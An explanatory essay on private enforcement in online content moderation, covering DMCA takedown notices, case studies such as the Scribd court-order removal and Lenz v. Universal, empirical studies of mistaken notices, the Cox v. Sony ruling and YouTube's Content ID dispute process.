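# When the harmed party decides what is taken down: private enforcement in content moderation and AI misuse reporting

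## Who decides what is removed, and why it matters

Content moderation is how online services decide which user material to carry, restrict or take down. Some decisions begin with the service's own staff or software, but many begin with an outside complaint, such as when a film studio finds a pirated copy of its film or a woman finds an intimate photograph of herself on a forum. The complaint is usually a notice, a formal statement that identifies the content and asks for action. The claimant is the person or organisation that sends the notice and says the content harms them or infringes their rights. The intermediary is the company that receives the notice because it hosts, links to or carries the content.

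A claimant in such a system can often choose which violations to pursue, how broadly, and how fast. This power is called enforcement discretion, and in criminal law it belongs mostly to police and prosecutors. In delegated enforcement, a law or a platform gives some of it to a private party. The obvious alternative is a neutral decider, meaning a court, regulator or review body with no stake in whether the content stays up, though neutral deciders tend to be slow and expensive. AI developers now face a similar choice when they receive misuse reports, which are messages telling them that someone has used a model to cause harm or break their rules. They have to decide how much influence the person reporting should have over what happens next.

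### One court order, ten days offline

In January 2011 Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, uploaded a US federal court order to Scribd, a document-hosting site. The order came from a dispute between sellers of virtual horses and virtual bunnies in the online world Second Life. Federal court documents carry no copyright in the United States, and the file stayed on Scribd undisturbed for fifteen years. In early February 2026, Scribd emailed him that it had removed the file because of a copyright notice under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), the 1998 US statute whose section 512 sets out a complaints procedure. *A First-Hand Look at the Messy Underbelly of DMCA 512(c) Takedowns* (Goldman, 2026) reproduces much of the correspondence that followed.

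The notice came from an agent who searches for infringing copies on behalf of several authors, acting here for The Daring English Teacher, Inc., a seller of classroom resources. She listed dozens of Scribd addresses, including the court order's. To identify the works supposedly infringed, she cited a shop page with 863 paid items.

Goldman sent Scribd a counter-notice, a formal objection to the removal. Scribd replied that it could restore the file only if the claimant withdrew the notice or did not respond within fourteen business days. (Goldman reads the statute as stricter, requiring the host to restore the material unless the claimant sues.) Ten days after the removal, the agent asked him for an image of the file, which she could no longer see, so that she could tell whether she had listed it in error. Goldman sent a copy from a web archive, but she had already retracted the notice. She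 explained that she had most likely "clicked a line above or below the intended target" in her search results. Scribd restored the file with its view counts and declared the counter-notice moot.

Scribd's press office later said that the law anticipates mistakes and that the process had corrected this one. That is partly fair, but the file came back because the claimant changed her mind. The uploader was also an expert in this statute, and he doubts that a typical user would have objected at all.

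### Six decisions inside one removal

A removal looks like a single event to the person on the receiving end. At least six separate decisions went into this one.

| Decision | What it settles | Who made it in the Scribd case |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the target | Which item draws a complaint | The agent, by searching for names, watermarks and keywords |
| Judging | Whether the item breaks a law or rule | The agent, on paper; Scribd apparently checked nothing |
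| Setting the breadth | How much comes down at once | The agent, with dozens of addresses in one notice |
| Setting the speed | Whether the item stays up while somebody checks | Scribd, which removed first and told the uploader afterwards |
| Forgiving | Which violations to leave alone | The agent and her client |
| Reversing | Whether and when the item comes back | The agent, by retracting |

"The harmed party decides" can describe quite different arrangements, depending on which row of the table the claimant controls. A court may judge the claim and let the claimant choose the targets, as when a judge orders internet providers to block pirate streams and the rights holder supplies the addresses. A platform may judge complaints itself and only review those from favoured claimants sooner, which is roughly the position of trusted flaggers in the European Union. Or a statute may set the deadline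 for removal, as US law does with its 48-hour limit for intimate images.

The powers to forgive and to reverse attract less attention than the others, but they can matter as much. In February 2026 Valve, which runs the Steam game store, took down Allumeria, an independent block-building game, after a notice on behalf of Microsoft, the owner of Minecraft. According to PC Gamer's *Microsoft has revoked the DMCA takedown that forced an indie Minecraft-like off Steam*, the notice contained side-by-side screenshots of the two games and listed no specific similarity. The developer told Kotaku that the claim came through Tracer.AI, a tool that automatically detects and removes suspected infringements. The creative chief of Mojang, the Microsoft studio behind Minecraft, said he had not known about it. Microsoft withdrew the notice, and the game was back about twelve hours after he began looking into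 it. Hytale, another game that closely resembles Minecraft, had received no legal threat that PC Gamer knew of. Microsoft could both forgive and reverse, but it is unclear whether any person there chose the target.

A claimant's notice can sometimes take content down even after a judge has intervened. *Big YouTube Channel Gets TRO Against Being Targeted by DMCA Copyright Takedown Notices* (Goldman, 2025) covers a dispute over the animated series Skibidi Toilet. A company called Next Level Apps had sent YouTube copyright notices against the series, and the channel's owner, Invisible Narratives, went to court. The judge saw evidence that Next Level had neither created nor owned the series, and temporarily barred it from sending more notices. In June 2025 the parties agreed to an injunction that also required Next Level to withdraw its earlier notices. Next Level missed one, and in October YouTube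 acted on it, removing an episode and keeping it offline for 57 days despite a counter-notice. In February 2026 the court held Next Level in contempt and ordered it to pay only the other side's legal costs.

### The arguments for and against delegation

The economists Becker and Stigler (1974), in *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers*, proposed letting private firms catch and prosecute offenders in return for the fine. Landes and Posner (1974), in *The Private Enforcement of Law*, replied that profit-seeking enforcers would tend to enforce the law too much and would have no reason to overlook the minor breaches that public officials let pass.

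The first argument for delegating online enforcement to claimants is that they look for harm done to them and usually find it before anyone else does. They also bear the loss, so they have a reason to keep pursuing a case when a regulator on a fixed budget would move on. A notice also takes minutes to send, while a lawsuit takes months, during which copies keep spreading.

Another argument is that copyright holders know what they own, while a host cannot readily tell which material is under copyright. A federal appeals court made this argument in *UMG Recordings v. Shelter Capital Partners*, a 2013 case about the video site Veoh, and cited a Senate report on the point. Someone looking briefly at a photograph on a website cannot work out whether it is still in copyright, whether the site has a licence, or whether the law permits the use anyway.

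This argument is good, but weaker than it sounds. In *Broadcast Yourself* (2010), a blog post written during its litigation with the media company Viacom, Google reported that Viacom had repeatedly demanded the removal of YouTube clips that Viacom itself had uploaded, and then asked for their return. Google had every reason to tell the story this way, but it is believable, because one department of a large company may not know what another has authorised. The same post describes Viacom executives who wanted clips of The Daily Show to stay up. Wu (2008), in *Tolerated Use*, named this pattern, in which owners know of technically infringing uses and put up with them. It is perhaps the best reason for letting the claimant decide which infringements to forgive, since a regulator could hardly guess which copies an owner secretly likes.

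All this conflicts with the old principle that nobody should judge their own cause. Claimants can make mistakes even in good faith, as the agent in the Scribd case seems to have done. The same court that praised copyright holders' knowledge noted that a notice "provides only a claim of infringement". Another objection is that much of the burden of a mistaken notice falls on others. Shavell (1997), in *The Fundamental Divergence Between the Private and the Social Motive to Use*, observed that a party deciding whether to litigate ignores the legal costs it imposes on others. A claimant sending a notice is in much the same position. The agent's error meant a few emails for her, but the uploader lost ten days and had to argue with Scribd, and readers lost access to a document that they may never have known was missing.

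A system can accept both sets of arguments. Claimants are well placed to find violations and motivated to pursue them, which is a reason to let them choose targets. They are also self-interested, and the speaker bears the loss when content is removed, so there is reason to have someone else judge claims and decide whether to reverse removals. In practice, though, whoever picks the target often ends up making those decisions too.

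### A model with invented numbers

Delegation can lead to over-removal, where content that is lawful and within the rules is removed or blocked, or to under-removal, where content that is unlawful or breaks the rules is left up. Most of the published evidence concerns over-removal. In a review of studies, the Stanford Center for Internet and Society acknowledges that many come from academics or advocates with a particular interest in free expression, and says it would like more data from people harmed by online content.

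A small model shows how the two errors trade off. Every number in it is invented. Let p be the probability that a file breaks the rules. Leaving a violation up costs 100, and removing lawful content costs 60, a loss that falls on the speaker and the audience. A neutral decider counts both:

- Leaving the file up has an expected cost of 100p.
- Removing it has an expected cost of 60(1 − p).

Removal is the better choice when 100p exceeds 60(1 − p), which happens when p is above 60/160, or 0.375.

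Now the decision belongs to a claimant who gains 100 from a correct removal, gains and loses nothing from a wrong one, and loses 1 by filing a notice. This claimant files whenever 100p is more than 1, so the threshold is 0.01. If a file has a 5 per cent chance of being a violation, the claimant expects to come out 4 ahead by filing, but everyone together expects to lose 57 if the file is removed and 5 if it stays. The claimant need not be malicious to file, because the claimant has no reason to count the 60 that others lose from a wrong removal.

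The natural fix is a penalty for wrong notices. If the claimant is sure to pay a penalty F for each one, the threshold becomes (1 + F)/(100 + F). A penalty of 20 raises it to 21/120, or 0.175, and a penalty of about 58 raises it to the neutral 0.375. That is close to the speaker's loss of 60 because the penalty makes the claimant bear that loss. It is slightly less than 60 because the filing cost already raises the threshold a little.

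This assumes that every wrong notice is penalized. If only one in a hundred is, the penalty has to be around 5,800 to have the same effect on a claimant who acts on expected value. Under section 512 of U.S. copyright law (Title 17 of the U.S. Code), a sender owes damages only for a knowing misrepresentation, so an honest mistake such as a misclick probably costs nothing. Penalties can also be too high. At F = 200, the threshold is 0.67, and people with reasonably good claims don't file them.

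Suppose the claimant is a business rival who gains 30 even from a wrong removal. Without a penalty, this claimant files against anything, and the corrective penalty rises to about 88. Sharon Bar-Ziv and Niva Elkin-Koren found something similar in a 2018 study, which the Stanford review summarises. Of the requests to remove Israeli pages from Google's search results, 66 per cent concerned reputation rather than copyright, and most of those came from one abusive requester. Among the genuine copyright requests, at least 88 per cent identified clear infringement. Most notices can be right even with a low threshold, and the problems come from the doubtful ones and a few determined senders.

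The other change is to increase the harm from leaving a violation up. If that harm is 1,000, as it might be for an intimate image, the neutral threshold drops to about 0.06. A neutral decider would then also remove on fairly weak evidence, which nearly closes the gap with the claimant.

### Why intermediaries comply

An intermediary could reject weak notices, but whether it does depends on its own costs. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that ignoring a valid notice costs the intermediary 100 in damages, removing lawful content costs it 2 in annoyed users, and checking a notice carefully costs 5. Removing content without checking costs at most 2 on average, so the intermediary never checks. It removes the content whenever p is above 2/102, or about 0.02. It therefore removes content with p between 0.02 and 0.375 that a neutral decider would have left up.

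Under US copyright law, a host that promptly removes material after a notice generally keeps its protection from damages. It is also not liable for a good-faith removal that turns out to be wrong, provided it tells the uploader and honours counter-notices. The Stanford review, whose author spent years on removals at Google, describes "if in doubt, take it down" as possibly just rational economics, especially for small companies without lawyers, though it notes that many larger companies do try to catch bad requests.

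Some researchers have tested intermediaries directly. In 2004 the Dutch group Bits of Freedom posted a nineteenth-century political essay, long out of copyright, with ten internet providers and then sent each a false infringement notice. Seven took it down. An Oxford team repeated the test with an essay by John Stuart Mill. The British provider removed it without question, while the American one first asked for the formal statements that US law requires. Rishabh Dara sent increasingly unreasonable requests to Indian intermediaries, and some removed material that the requests had not targeted. These tests are small and at least one is old, but their results fit the model. So do those of a laboratory experiment by Lenka Fiala and Martin Husovec, in which platforms made fewer wrong removals when they had to pay for them.

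Liability for ignoring notices has recently become less certain in the United States. On 25 March 2026, in *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment*, the Supreme Court threw out a billion-dollar verdict that music companies had won against an internet provider that kept serving customers after repeated infringement notices. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026), knowing that customers infringe is no longer enough for contributory liability; the provider must have induced the infringement or tailored its service to it.

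In the model, if the expected cost of ignoring a valid notice falls from 100 to 1, the intermediary's threshold rises from 0.02 to 0.67, and the intermediary goes from removing too much to removing too little. Justice Sotomayor warned of a similar effect, saying that internet providers now have little reason to keep following the DMCA. Practising lawyers seem less worried. Perkins Coie's *Supreme Court Narrows Contributory Copyright Infringement Liability for Service Providers* expects most providers to keep complying for the extra protection, and an attorney interviewed in Bloomberg Government's *Cox's Supreme Court Win Damaging—Not Fatal—to Copyright Owners* did not think the ruling gave platforms a licence to ignore notices.

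## Copyright notices under the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act

Section 512 has governed copyright complaints on the US internet since 1998. *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (Urban, Karaganis and Schofield, 2016) describes how other countries copied it and platforms borrowed its procedure for complaints about trademarks and abusive speech.

Section 512 does not require hosts to comply with notices. A host that ignores them only loses a defence it could have used if a copyright owner sued. The defence is valuable because US courts can award damages for each infringed work without proof of loss. According to the Congressional Research Service, these damages usually range from $750 to $30,000 per work, rising to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. Within the usual range, a host that lost a case over 10,000 songs would owe at least $7.5 million.

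### What a notice must contain

The defence comes with conditions. The host must register an agent to receive complaints. It must not earn money directly from infringement that it has the power to control. It must also act promptly once it learns of infringing material, whether from a notice or in some other way. Under the U.S. Code, a notice needs, in substance, six things:

1. the signature of someone with authority to act for the copyright owner;
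2. the name of the copyrighted work, or a "representative list" if the complaint covers many works on one site;
3. the material to remove, with enough information to find it;
4. the sender's contact details;
5. a statement that the sender believes in good faith that neither the owner, the owner's agent nor the law authorises the use;
6. a statement that the notice is accurate and, under penalty of perjury, that the sender may act for the owner.

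Senders of takedown notices swear under penalty of perjury only that they represent the copyright owner. For the claim of infringement, a good-faith belief is enough.

Claimants and platforms have disputed the second item for years. One court rejected notices that pointed to a folder of 15,000 images and offered a password. Another rejected a list of musicians that named no songs. A third accepted a notice that gave web addresses where the host could look up the sender's models and copyright information. The Scribd notice, which identified its works by linking to a shop with 863 items, is probably a borderline case.

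A host may disregard a notice that doesn't identify the work or the material, or that omits the sender's contact details. If the notice includes all three but lacks something else, the host must ask the sender for the rest, or the notice may still count against it. Rejecting a defective notice therefore takes more legal judgement than removing the material, which takes almost none.

### The counter-notice and the two-week wait

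After a removal, the host must promptly tell the uploader, who can respond with a counter-notice. The host passes this to the claimant, then restores the material 10 to 14 business days after receiving the counter-notice, unless the claimant has gone to court by then. A host that follows these steps is not liable for restoring the material, even if it infringes.

| | Claimant's notice | Uploader's counter-notice |
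|---|---|---|
| Sworn under penalty of perjury | That the sender may act for the copyright owner | That the uploader believes in good faith that the removal was a mistake |
| Personal details | Enough to contact the sender | Name, address and telephone number, which go to the claimant |
| Exposure to a lawsuit | No commitment | Consent to the jurisdiction of a federal court, and to receiving legal papers from the claimant |
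| Effect on the material | Prompt removal | Return after at least 10 business days, unless the claimant sues |

The process burdens the uploader more than the claimant at every step. The wait before material is restored applies even when the mistake is obvious, and a host that restores it early takes a legal risk. Two weeks offline may not matter much for a fifteen-year-old court order, but a shop's product page taken down in December can miss most of the holiday season. The providers that Urban and colleagues interviewed generally called the counter-notice impractical and said that people rarely used it.

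Copyright owners dislike the procedure too. Madigan and Hartline, in *Separating Fact from Fiction in the Notice and Takedown Debate*, point out that an infringer can get a copy back online by submitting a form, and the owner must then accept this or pay for a federal lawsuit. Their objection is fair, at least for a photographer or a small record label. The statute doesn't assign an official to review the dispute, so a neutral party decides it only if someone can afford to sue.

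The law does not require search engines to tell a site's owner when they remove a result, because they have no account relationship with the sites they list.

Claimants can also find out who an uploader is without waiting for a counter-notice. They file a copy of the notice with a federal court, along with a sworn promise to use the name only to protect their copyright. If the filing is complete and correct, the clerk issues a subpoena to the host, and no judge has to consider whether the claim has merit.

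### How notices become account bans

To keep its defence, a service must also adopt, announce and reasonably carry out a policy of closing the accounts of repeat infringers "in appropriate circumstances". The statute does not define a repeat infringer. Many services count notices, often as "strikes", because notices are the information they have.

This makes a wrong notice more harmful. An uploader who ignores one mistaken removal may later lose the whole account, including material nobody complained about. Services have reason to be strict, because weak policies have proved expensive. Cox, the internet provider in the 2026 Supreme Court case, had earlier lost its section 512 defence because its policy on repeat infringers was inadequate. Without that defence, Cox faced a jury, which awarded the music companies $1 billion. An appeals court set that award aside in 2024, and in 2026 the Supreme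 Court reversed the remaining finding of contributory liability.

### Lenz and the penalty for false notices

The main check on this system is section 512(f), which makes claimants pay damages, including costs and lawyers' fees, if they knowingly misrepresent that material is infringing. It applies equally to uploaders who knowingly misrepresent that material was removed by mistake. The difficulty is the word "knowingly". The leading case on it is *Lenz v. Universal Music*, from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, in an opinion amended in March 2016.

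In February 2007 Stephanie Lenz posted a 29-second video of her two young children dancing in the kitchen to Prince's song "Let's Go Crazy". Universal, which administered Prince's copyrights, had an assistant in its legal department search YouTube for Prince's songs every day. He selected videos in which a song was recognisable and was the focus, and passed over those with only a second of music or with a song in the background of a noisy bar. His guidelines did not mention fair use, the rule that permits some unlicensed copying for purposes such as criticism, news reporting and teaching. He noticed that the song played throughout Lenz's video and that she asked her toddler what he thought of the music, and he added the video to a takedown notice that listed more than 200 others.

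YouTube removed the video in early June. Lenz sent a counter-notice two days after YouTube told her, but Universal objected that she had not properly made the required statement under penalty of perjury. She found lawyers who would work for free and sent another counter-notice, and YouTube restored the video in mid-July, about six weeks after removing it. She then sued under section 512(f).

The judges agreed with her in part. They held that the law authorises fair use, so a claimant must consider it before stating that the law does not authorise a use. A claimant who skips this step can owe damages. But the ruling weakens this duty considerably, because the judges asked only what the claimant actually believed, following their own 2004 decision in *Rossi v. Motion Picture Association of America*. Under *Rossi*, a copyright owner who makes an honest mistake is not liable, even if the mistake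 was unreasonable. If a claimant has considered fair use and sincerely believes the use is not fair, the court will not second-guess that belief, even if the judges would have decided differently.

The exception for wilful blindness is hard to use because the uploader must show that the claimant thought there was a high probability of fair use and then deliberately avoided finding out. Lenz had no evidence that Universal had ever thought about the probability. A jury still had to decide whether the assistant's routine of asking if the song was the video's focus was close enough to considering fair use.

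Judge Milan Smith disagreed with his two colleagues on this last point and would have ruled for Lenz without a trial. Universal admitted that it had not considered fair use, so in his view it knew that it had no basis for claiming a belief about it. He drew on an old rule in fraud law that a person makes a knowing misrepresentation by asserting something while aware that they don't know whether it is true.

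Smith's reading would give claimants better incentives because it would penalise them for not checking their claims. In the model with invented numbers, a penalty raises the claimant's filing threshold only if the claimant expects to pay it. Under the majority's test a careless claimant expects to pay nothing, so the threshold stays near 1 per cent. That test also leaves a claimant who checks closely and starts to have doubts more exposed to liability than one who never checks.

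The best opposing argument is that fair use is hard to judge. In a case about course readings at Georgia State University, a judge took 213 pages to analyze 48 uses. It would be harsh to penalize an assistant for getting such a question wrong. But Smith would only have required the assistant to consider fair use, which his colleagues also said the law requires.

A successful claim under section 512(f) may not bring much money either. The court allowed Lenz to seek nominal damages, a token sum for an injury with no measurable cost, and left open whether she could recover the expense of the lawsuit. The provision works best against a claimant who clearly knew the notice was unjustified. In 2004 a California judge found that Diebold, a voting machine maker, had used copyright letters to suppress embarrassing material and had known the letters would have this effect.

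### What the 2006 and 2016 studies found

The best-known measurements of how often notices are wrong are now dated. Jennifer Urban and Laura Quilter published the first in 2006, after reading all 876 notices that a public archive had received between January 2002 and August 2005, when people still wrote most notices individually. Nearly 10 per cent of the notices failed the legal requirements, and another 31 per cent raised serious questions about the copyright claim itself.

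The 2016 report by Urban and colleagues covers a very different period, when software was sending notices by the million. For one of its three studies, the researchers confidentially surveyed or interviewed nearly three dozen online services and notice senders. Most of the services still received few notices and had people read them. A smaller group received huge numbers of automated notices and had automated its own handling in response. Some had gone beyond what the law requires, with filters, private agreements or tools that let favoured claimants remove material directly. Services generally removed material when in doubt, and some did not want to "bet the company" on a dispute over a user's upload.

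The other two studies used notices from Lumen, the archive that, then under a different name, had supplied the 2006 study. The researchers obtained 288,675 notices from May to October 2013, which contained more than 108 million requests, each typically to remove one web address. They drew one random sample of 1,826 from all the requests and another of 1,732 from those about Google's image search.

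Graduate law students at Berkeley then reviewed the samples by hand, using a detailed handbook, and the lead researchers spot-checked their work. The students compared the work in each request with the material it targeted, and recorded whether the request identified both clearly, whether the use had features that favour fair use, and whether the complaint concerned copyright at all. When the evidence was unclear, they sided with the claimant. They could not examine the targeted material in 26 per cent of the main sample, usually because it was gone, and they assumed those requests were valid unless something else suggested otherwise. They also accepted descriptions as vague as "video and image series by" a named company. Their figures are therefore more likely to understate the problems than to overstate them.

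Almost all of the main sample concerned Google's web search. Agents working for copyright owners sent 91.8 per cent of the sample, and 95.4 per cent came through a Google programme for trusted senders. In 4.2 per cent of requests, the targeted material clearly did not match the copyrighted work. At that rate, there were about 4.5 million mismatched requests over the full six months, with a margin of error from 2 million to 7 million. A notice to protect the singer Usher targeted a film called *The House of Usher*, and one for the television series *Girls* targeted an episode of *New Girl*. Some senders were not checking whether their targets still existed. MarkMonitor, an enforcement firm that acts for large companies, sent 57,555 requests against four file-sharing sites that had closed in 2012.

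If the less clear-cut problems count as well, 28.4 per cent of the web search requests were questionable. For image search the figure was 70.2 per cent, but more than half of those requests came from one woman in Sweden, whom the researchers call Ella Miller. She sent Google almost a million requests in six months, mostly to remove forum posts that she considered defamatory or threatening. Her complaints may well have deserved sympathy, but copyright law does not cover them.

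| Possible problem | Web search | Image search, without Miller |
|---|---|---|
| Any | 28.4% | 36.8% |
| Failed to identify the work or the material properly, or missed another legal requirement | 15.4% | 2.9% |
| Possible fair use | 7.3% | 11.6% |
| Complaint not suited to a copyright notice | 2.3% | 15.1% |

The image search senders were mostly individuals and small businesses acting for themselves. Some wanted to remove photographs of themselves, although the photographer probably owned the copyright. A French theme park wanted an image removed because it no longer matched the park's branding. About 6 per cent of the requests concerned product photographs, and in these the sender and the target were typically in the same line of business.

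Google reported that it acted on 97.5 per cent of requests in the period. If that rate and the 28.4 per cent applied to the same requests, Google must have granted at least 91 per cent of the questionable ones (25.9 of every 28.4). This is only a rough calculation, because the two figures cover different sets of notices and Google left some of the requests it refused out of the archive.

### The critics' case

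The report attracted fierce criticism, much of it about its funding. Google had helped fund the work through a gift to the American Assembly, a policy institute at Columbia University where one of the three authors worked. The Register (2016) called it "a lobbying effort lightly disguised as a dispassionate intellectual exercise". The authors had disclosed the gift and said that no funder directed the work or saw the results before publication. Nova Southeastern University's *Google Funded Study Concludes Google Needs More Legal Protection From Small Copyright* accepts this but argues that the authors' sympathies were close to Google's anyway, noting that all five of their proposed legal reforms would have put burdens on senders.

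The criticism of the report's sample is more useful than the criticism of its funding, which is a reason to read the report carefully but doesn't show which numbers are wrong. Because 99.8 per cent of the requests went to one company's search engine, the data cannot show how notices work at hosts such as YouTube or Facebook, where people post their own material. The report acknowledges this but still makes recommendations for the whole system. The interviews were also lopsided. IPWatchdog, an intellectual property news site, counted 29 service providers and only six notice senders, all of them large copyright owners or their representatives. The researchers did not interview anyone whose material had been taken down.

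Madigan and Hartline also think that "questionable" covers too much. They argue that mashups, remixes and cover versions are not automatically fair use, and that the researchers had too little information to analyse any of them fully. They add that Google evidently acted on nearly all the notices that supposedly failed to locate the material. This last argument is weak, because a company that risks damages for ignoring a notice, and nothing for wrongly removing a search result, will comply either way. The fair use objection is stronger. A sceptic could discard the fair use category and much of the identification category, and still be left with most of the 4.2 per cent that were plain mismatches.

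Miller's share of the image requests reflects how many she actually sent, so a fair sample had to include her. The Nova critique is wrong to treat her share as a bad draw that the researchers should have thrown out and repeated. But a result that depends on one person's quarrel would probably be different six months later, and 36.8 per cent is the better guide to what other senders were doing.

It is also hard to say how much lawful speech these errors removed. About 70 per cent of the web search requests targeted torrent and file search sites, where a mismatched notice may hide a link to another pirated film. The image search errors are more worrying, though there were few of them. Excluding Miller, a quarter of the image search requests targeted social media, and another 15.6 per cent targeted personal sites or blogs. More than half of the possible fair uses were on news sites.

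### The Copyright Office's view

In May 2020 the US Copyright Office, which advises Congress, published a report on section 512 after more than four years of work. It concluded that the balance Congress had struck in 1998 had tilted against rights holders. The Office thought courts had been too lenient with online services on questions such as what counts as knowledge of infringement and how firmly a service must deal with repeat infringers. It recommended adjusting the law rather than replacing it.

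Copyright holders' main complaint is that removed material comes back. Maria Schneider, a Grammy-winning composer, told a congressional hearing in 2014 that she spent "countless hours" trying to get illegal copies of her music taken down, "mostly unsuccessfully". Someone in her position can choose which copies to report, but the work is mostly unpaid.

Urban and colleagues' findings are largely compatible with the Office's. They counted mistaken notices, while the Office asked whether correct notices achieve enough, and a system can make millions of mistakes and still leave most piracy untouched. The rights holders they interviewed also complained that notices achieve too little, especially against foreign sites that ignore them. Urban and colleagues and the Office disagree mainly about remedies. Pressing services to remove more would probably help Schneider, but without a better check on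 notices it would also increase over-removal.

Urban and colleagues wanted senders to swear to the infringement claim itself, and uploaders to get their material back without the ten-day wait. They also wanted a lower standard of proof in cases against senders of bogus notices, and higher penalties. Section 512 has not changed on any of these points.

One of their interviews suggests a less adversarial approach. In 2011, several large internet providers agreed with film and music companies on a common system of warnings for customers who repeatedly infringed copyright. One provider said this had cut the notices it received from a million a year to around 100,000. Fewer notices presumably mean fewer mistaken ones, but customers have to rely on whatever protections the companies write into the deal.

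### Fake notices and takedowns for hire

Most of the errors in the 2013 sample look like carelessness, but later cases involve alleged deliberate abuse. In November 2023 Google sued two men in a federal court in California, alleging that they had used at least 65 accounts to send thousands of fraudulent notices against more than 117,000 web addresses in order to remove competitors' pages from its search results. A decade earlier, Google had acted on 97.5 per cent of requests.

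A complaint filed in Florida in November 2026 describes a market for the same service. Van der Sar's *Copyright-Strike-for-Hire* reports on the dispute between two Miami sellers of $120 photo books about dog breeds. The Dog Book says its rival, Remus Collection, first asked Instagram followers to report The Dog Book as a scam. Instagram suspended The Dog Book's account in September. Remus Collection's lawyer then agreed in writing that the accusations would stop, but The Dog Book's replacement accounts were taken down too.

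In early October Meta received six copyright notices against The Dog Book's posts. Meta acted on them even though all six named "The dog book" as the owner of the rights, which made The Dog Book appear to be complaining about its own photographs.

A man using the name Fix My Brand then got in touch and said a client was paying him $1,000 to get the accounts banned. He offered to withdraw the notices if The Dog Book took its pages offline for 30 hours so that he could collect his fee. The company tried this at least once, but he complained that the pages had come back after 18 hours and that he had not been paid. When the company named Remus and its principals as the people behind the job, he said yes. The Dog Book puts its losses at more than $600,000 and is suing for misrepresentation under the DMCA, among other things. No court has tested any of these claims, and the defendants had not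 yet appeared in the case. Van der Sar knows of no earlier US lawsuit against a seller of takedowns.

If the allegations are true, the notices worked because Meta closes the accounts of repeat infringers and did not establish who was really complaining. The contractor was also selling the reversal of account bans, and his Telegram channel now advertises "Account Ban + Unban".

*Lenz* would be little obstacle here, since a person who impersonates a company in order to accuse it of infringement can hardly claim to have acted in good faith. Finding the sender and collecting damages would be harder. Google can pay lawyers to pursue people who hide behind dozens of accounts, but a small bookseller will usually find it cheaper to negotiate, as this one did at first.

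### Whether Cox v. Sony removes the pressure to comply

Services comply with notices mainly to avoid liability, and the Supreme Court reduced that risk in *Cox*. All nine justices ruled for the internet provider, but only seven joined the opinion that limits liability to providers that induce infringement or offer a service tailored to it. The music companies argued that this rule would leave section 512 with no effect. Justice Thomas replied for the majority that the section provides defences and does not create liability.

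Nova Southeastern University's *Supreme Court Sends DMCA Safe Harbor to the Dustbin* questions the need for a defence against a liability that no longer exists. Cox's lawyer had agreed at oral argument that the defence would not "do anything at all" after such a ruling. The Mass Law Blog concludes that a provider can now ignore takedown notices without contributory liability, as long as it does not promote infringement.

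This is probably right for companies that only carry traffic, but it goes too far for hosts. Cotropia and Gibson (2026), in *Getting Online Copyright Right*, welcome the decision and consider it clear for internet providers, but think it leaves an open question for platforms such as YouTube. A host that keeps a video online after a notice identifying it can now argue that it knew about the infringement but did not intend it, and it is not yet clear whether courts will accept this. Hosts still face vicarious liability, which applies to a company that profits directly from infringement it could stop. Cox avoided this liability in the lower court because it charged a flat monthly fee whatever its customers did. A video site that sells advertising next to a pirated film would find that argument harder to make.

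Search engines may benefit more from the ruling than anyone except internet providers. Cotropia and Gibson suggest that linking to infringing material, without encouraging infringement, may no longer create liability. Nearly all the requests in the 2013 archive were for Google to remove links, so the ruling could greatly weaken the legal force of the kind of notice researchers have studied most.

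Urban and colleagues had wanted Congress to cut the damages that make services afraid to refuse doubtful notices. *Cox* reduces the same fear in another way, which makes it safer for a host to check a claim before acting on it. It also makes it safer to ignore correct claims, and an independent musician has much less bargaining power than a film studio to make a host comply. The Congressional Research Service suggests that if services do stop complying, Congress could define contributory infringement itself or make parts of section 512 compulsory.

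## Automated copyright claims on YouTube and Meta

Section 512 applies to YouTube, but statutory notices make up a tiny share of the copyright complaints there. Most complaints go through Content ID, a matching system whose rules YouTube writes itself. YouTube launched it in 2007, the year Viacom sued the company for $1 billion. According to TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.5 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2025*, 4,454 rights holders used Content ID that year and accounted for 99.48 per cent of all copyright actions on the site.

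### How a match becomes a block or a payment

A rights holder with access gives YouTube a reference file, which is a copy of the song, film or broadcast it owns, and lists the countries where it holds the rights. It also chooses in advance whether to block any matching video, run advertisements on it and collect the money, or only track how many people watch it. The choice can differ by country.

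Software then compares every new upload with the reference files. According to YouTube's guide for rights holders, the system automatically claims a matching video and applies the chosen instruction before the video goes public. It also scans older uploads, starting with recent and popular ones. *Platform Governance and Automated Enforcement* (Arnórsson, Bechtold and colleagues, 2026) describes how the software checks music first for the same recording and then for the same melody, so a cover version can lead to a claim by the song's publisher.

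Nobody at YouTube reviews an individual claim before it takes effect. According to YouTube's *Best practices for references*, rights holders can set a minimum length for a match or have their own reviewers check doubtful matches manually. The claimant therefore makes most of the decisions that were spread over several emails in the Scribd case, and makes them before the video exists.

Since October 2024, YouTube has blocked any vertical video between one and three minutes long that receives a copyright claim, even if the claimant chose only to track it.

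Because the system is automatic, a single bad reference file can trigger claims on thousands of videos. YouTube gives the example of a news channel that uploaded NASA's public domain footage of a Mars rover. The system then claimed other channels' videos containing the same footage, including NASA's own.

### Who reviews an objection

An uploader who thinks a claim is wrong can dispute it. The claimant is the first to review the dispute, and also the second.

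| Stage | Who decides | What can happen |
|---|---|---|
| Dispute | The claimant, within 30 days | The claimant releases the claim, reinstates it or asks YouTube to remove the video. Silence releases the claim. |
| Appeal | The claimant, within 7 days | The claimant releases the claim or files a formal removal request. Silence releases the claim. |
| Removal request | YouTube, which checks that the request is legally complete | The video comes down and the channel gets a copyright strike. |
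| Counter-notice | YouTube checks the form, then the claimant chooses whether to sue | The video returns unless the claimant starts legal action within 10 business days. |
| Legal action | A court, or in some cases the US Copyright Claims Board | A neutral decider finally considers who is right. |

If the claim blocks the video, some uploaders can skip the dispute and go straight to an appeal. YouTube holds the advertising money until the disagreement is resolved, then pays it to whoever wins.

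YouTube's *Dispute a Content ID claim* defends this arrangement by saying that YouTube doesn't know who has licensed what and cannot decide what counts as fair use. The appeal is supposed to make the claimant think harder, because the claimant must now make a formal legal request instead of just repeating the claim. This discourages bluffing, but it also raises the risk for the uploader, because a valid removal request brings a strike and a Content ID claim does not. The claimant can file a removal request at any point in the dispute.

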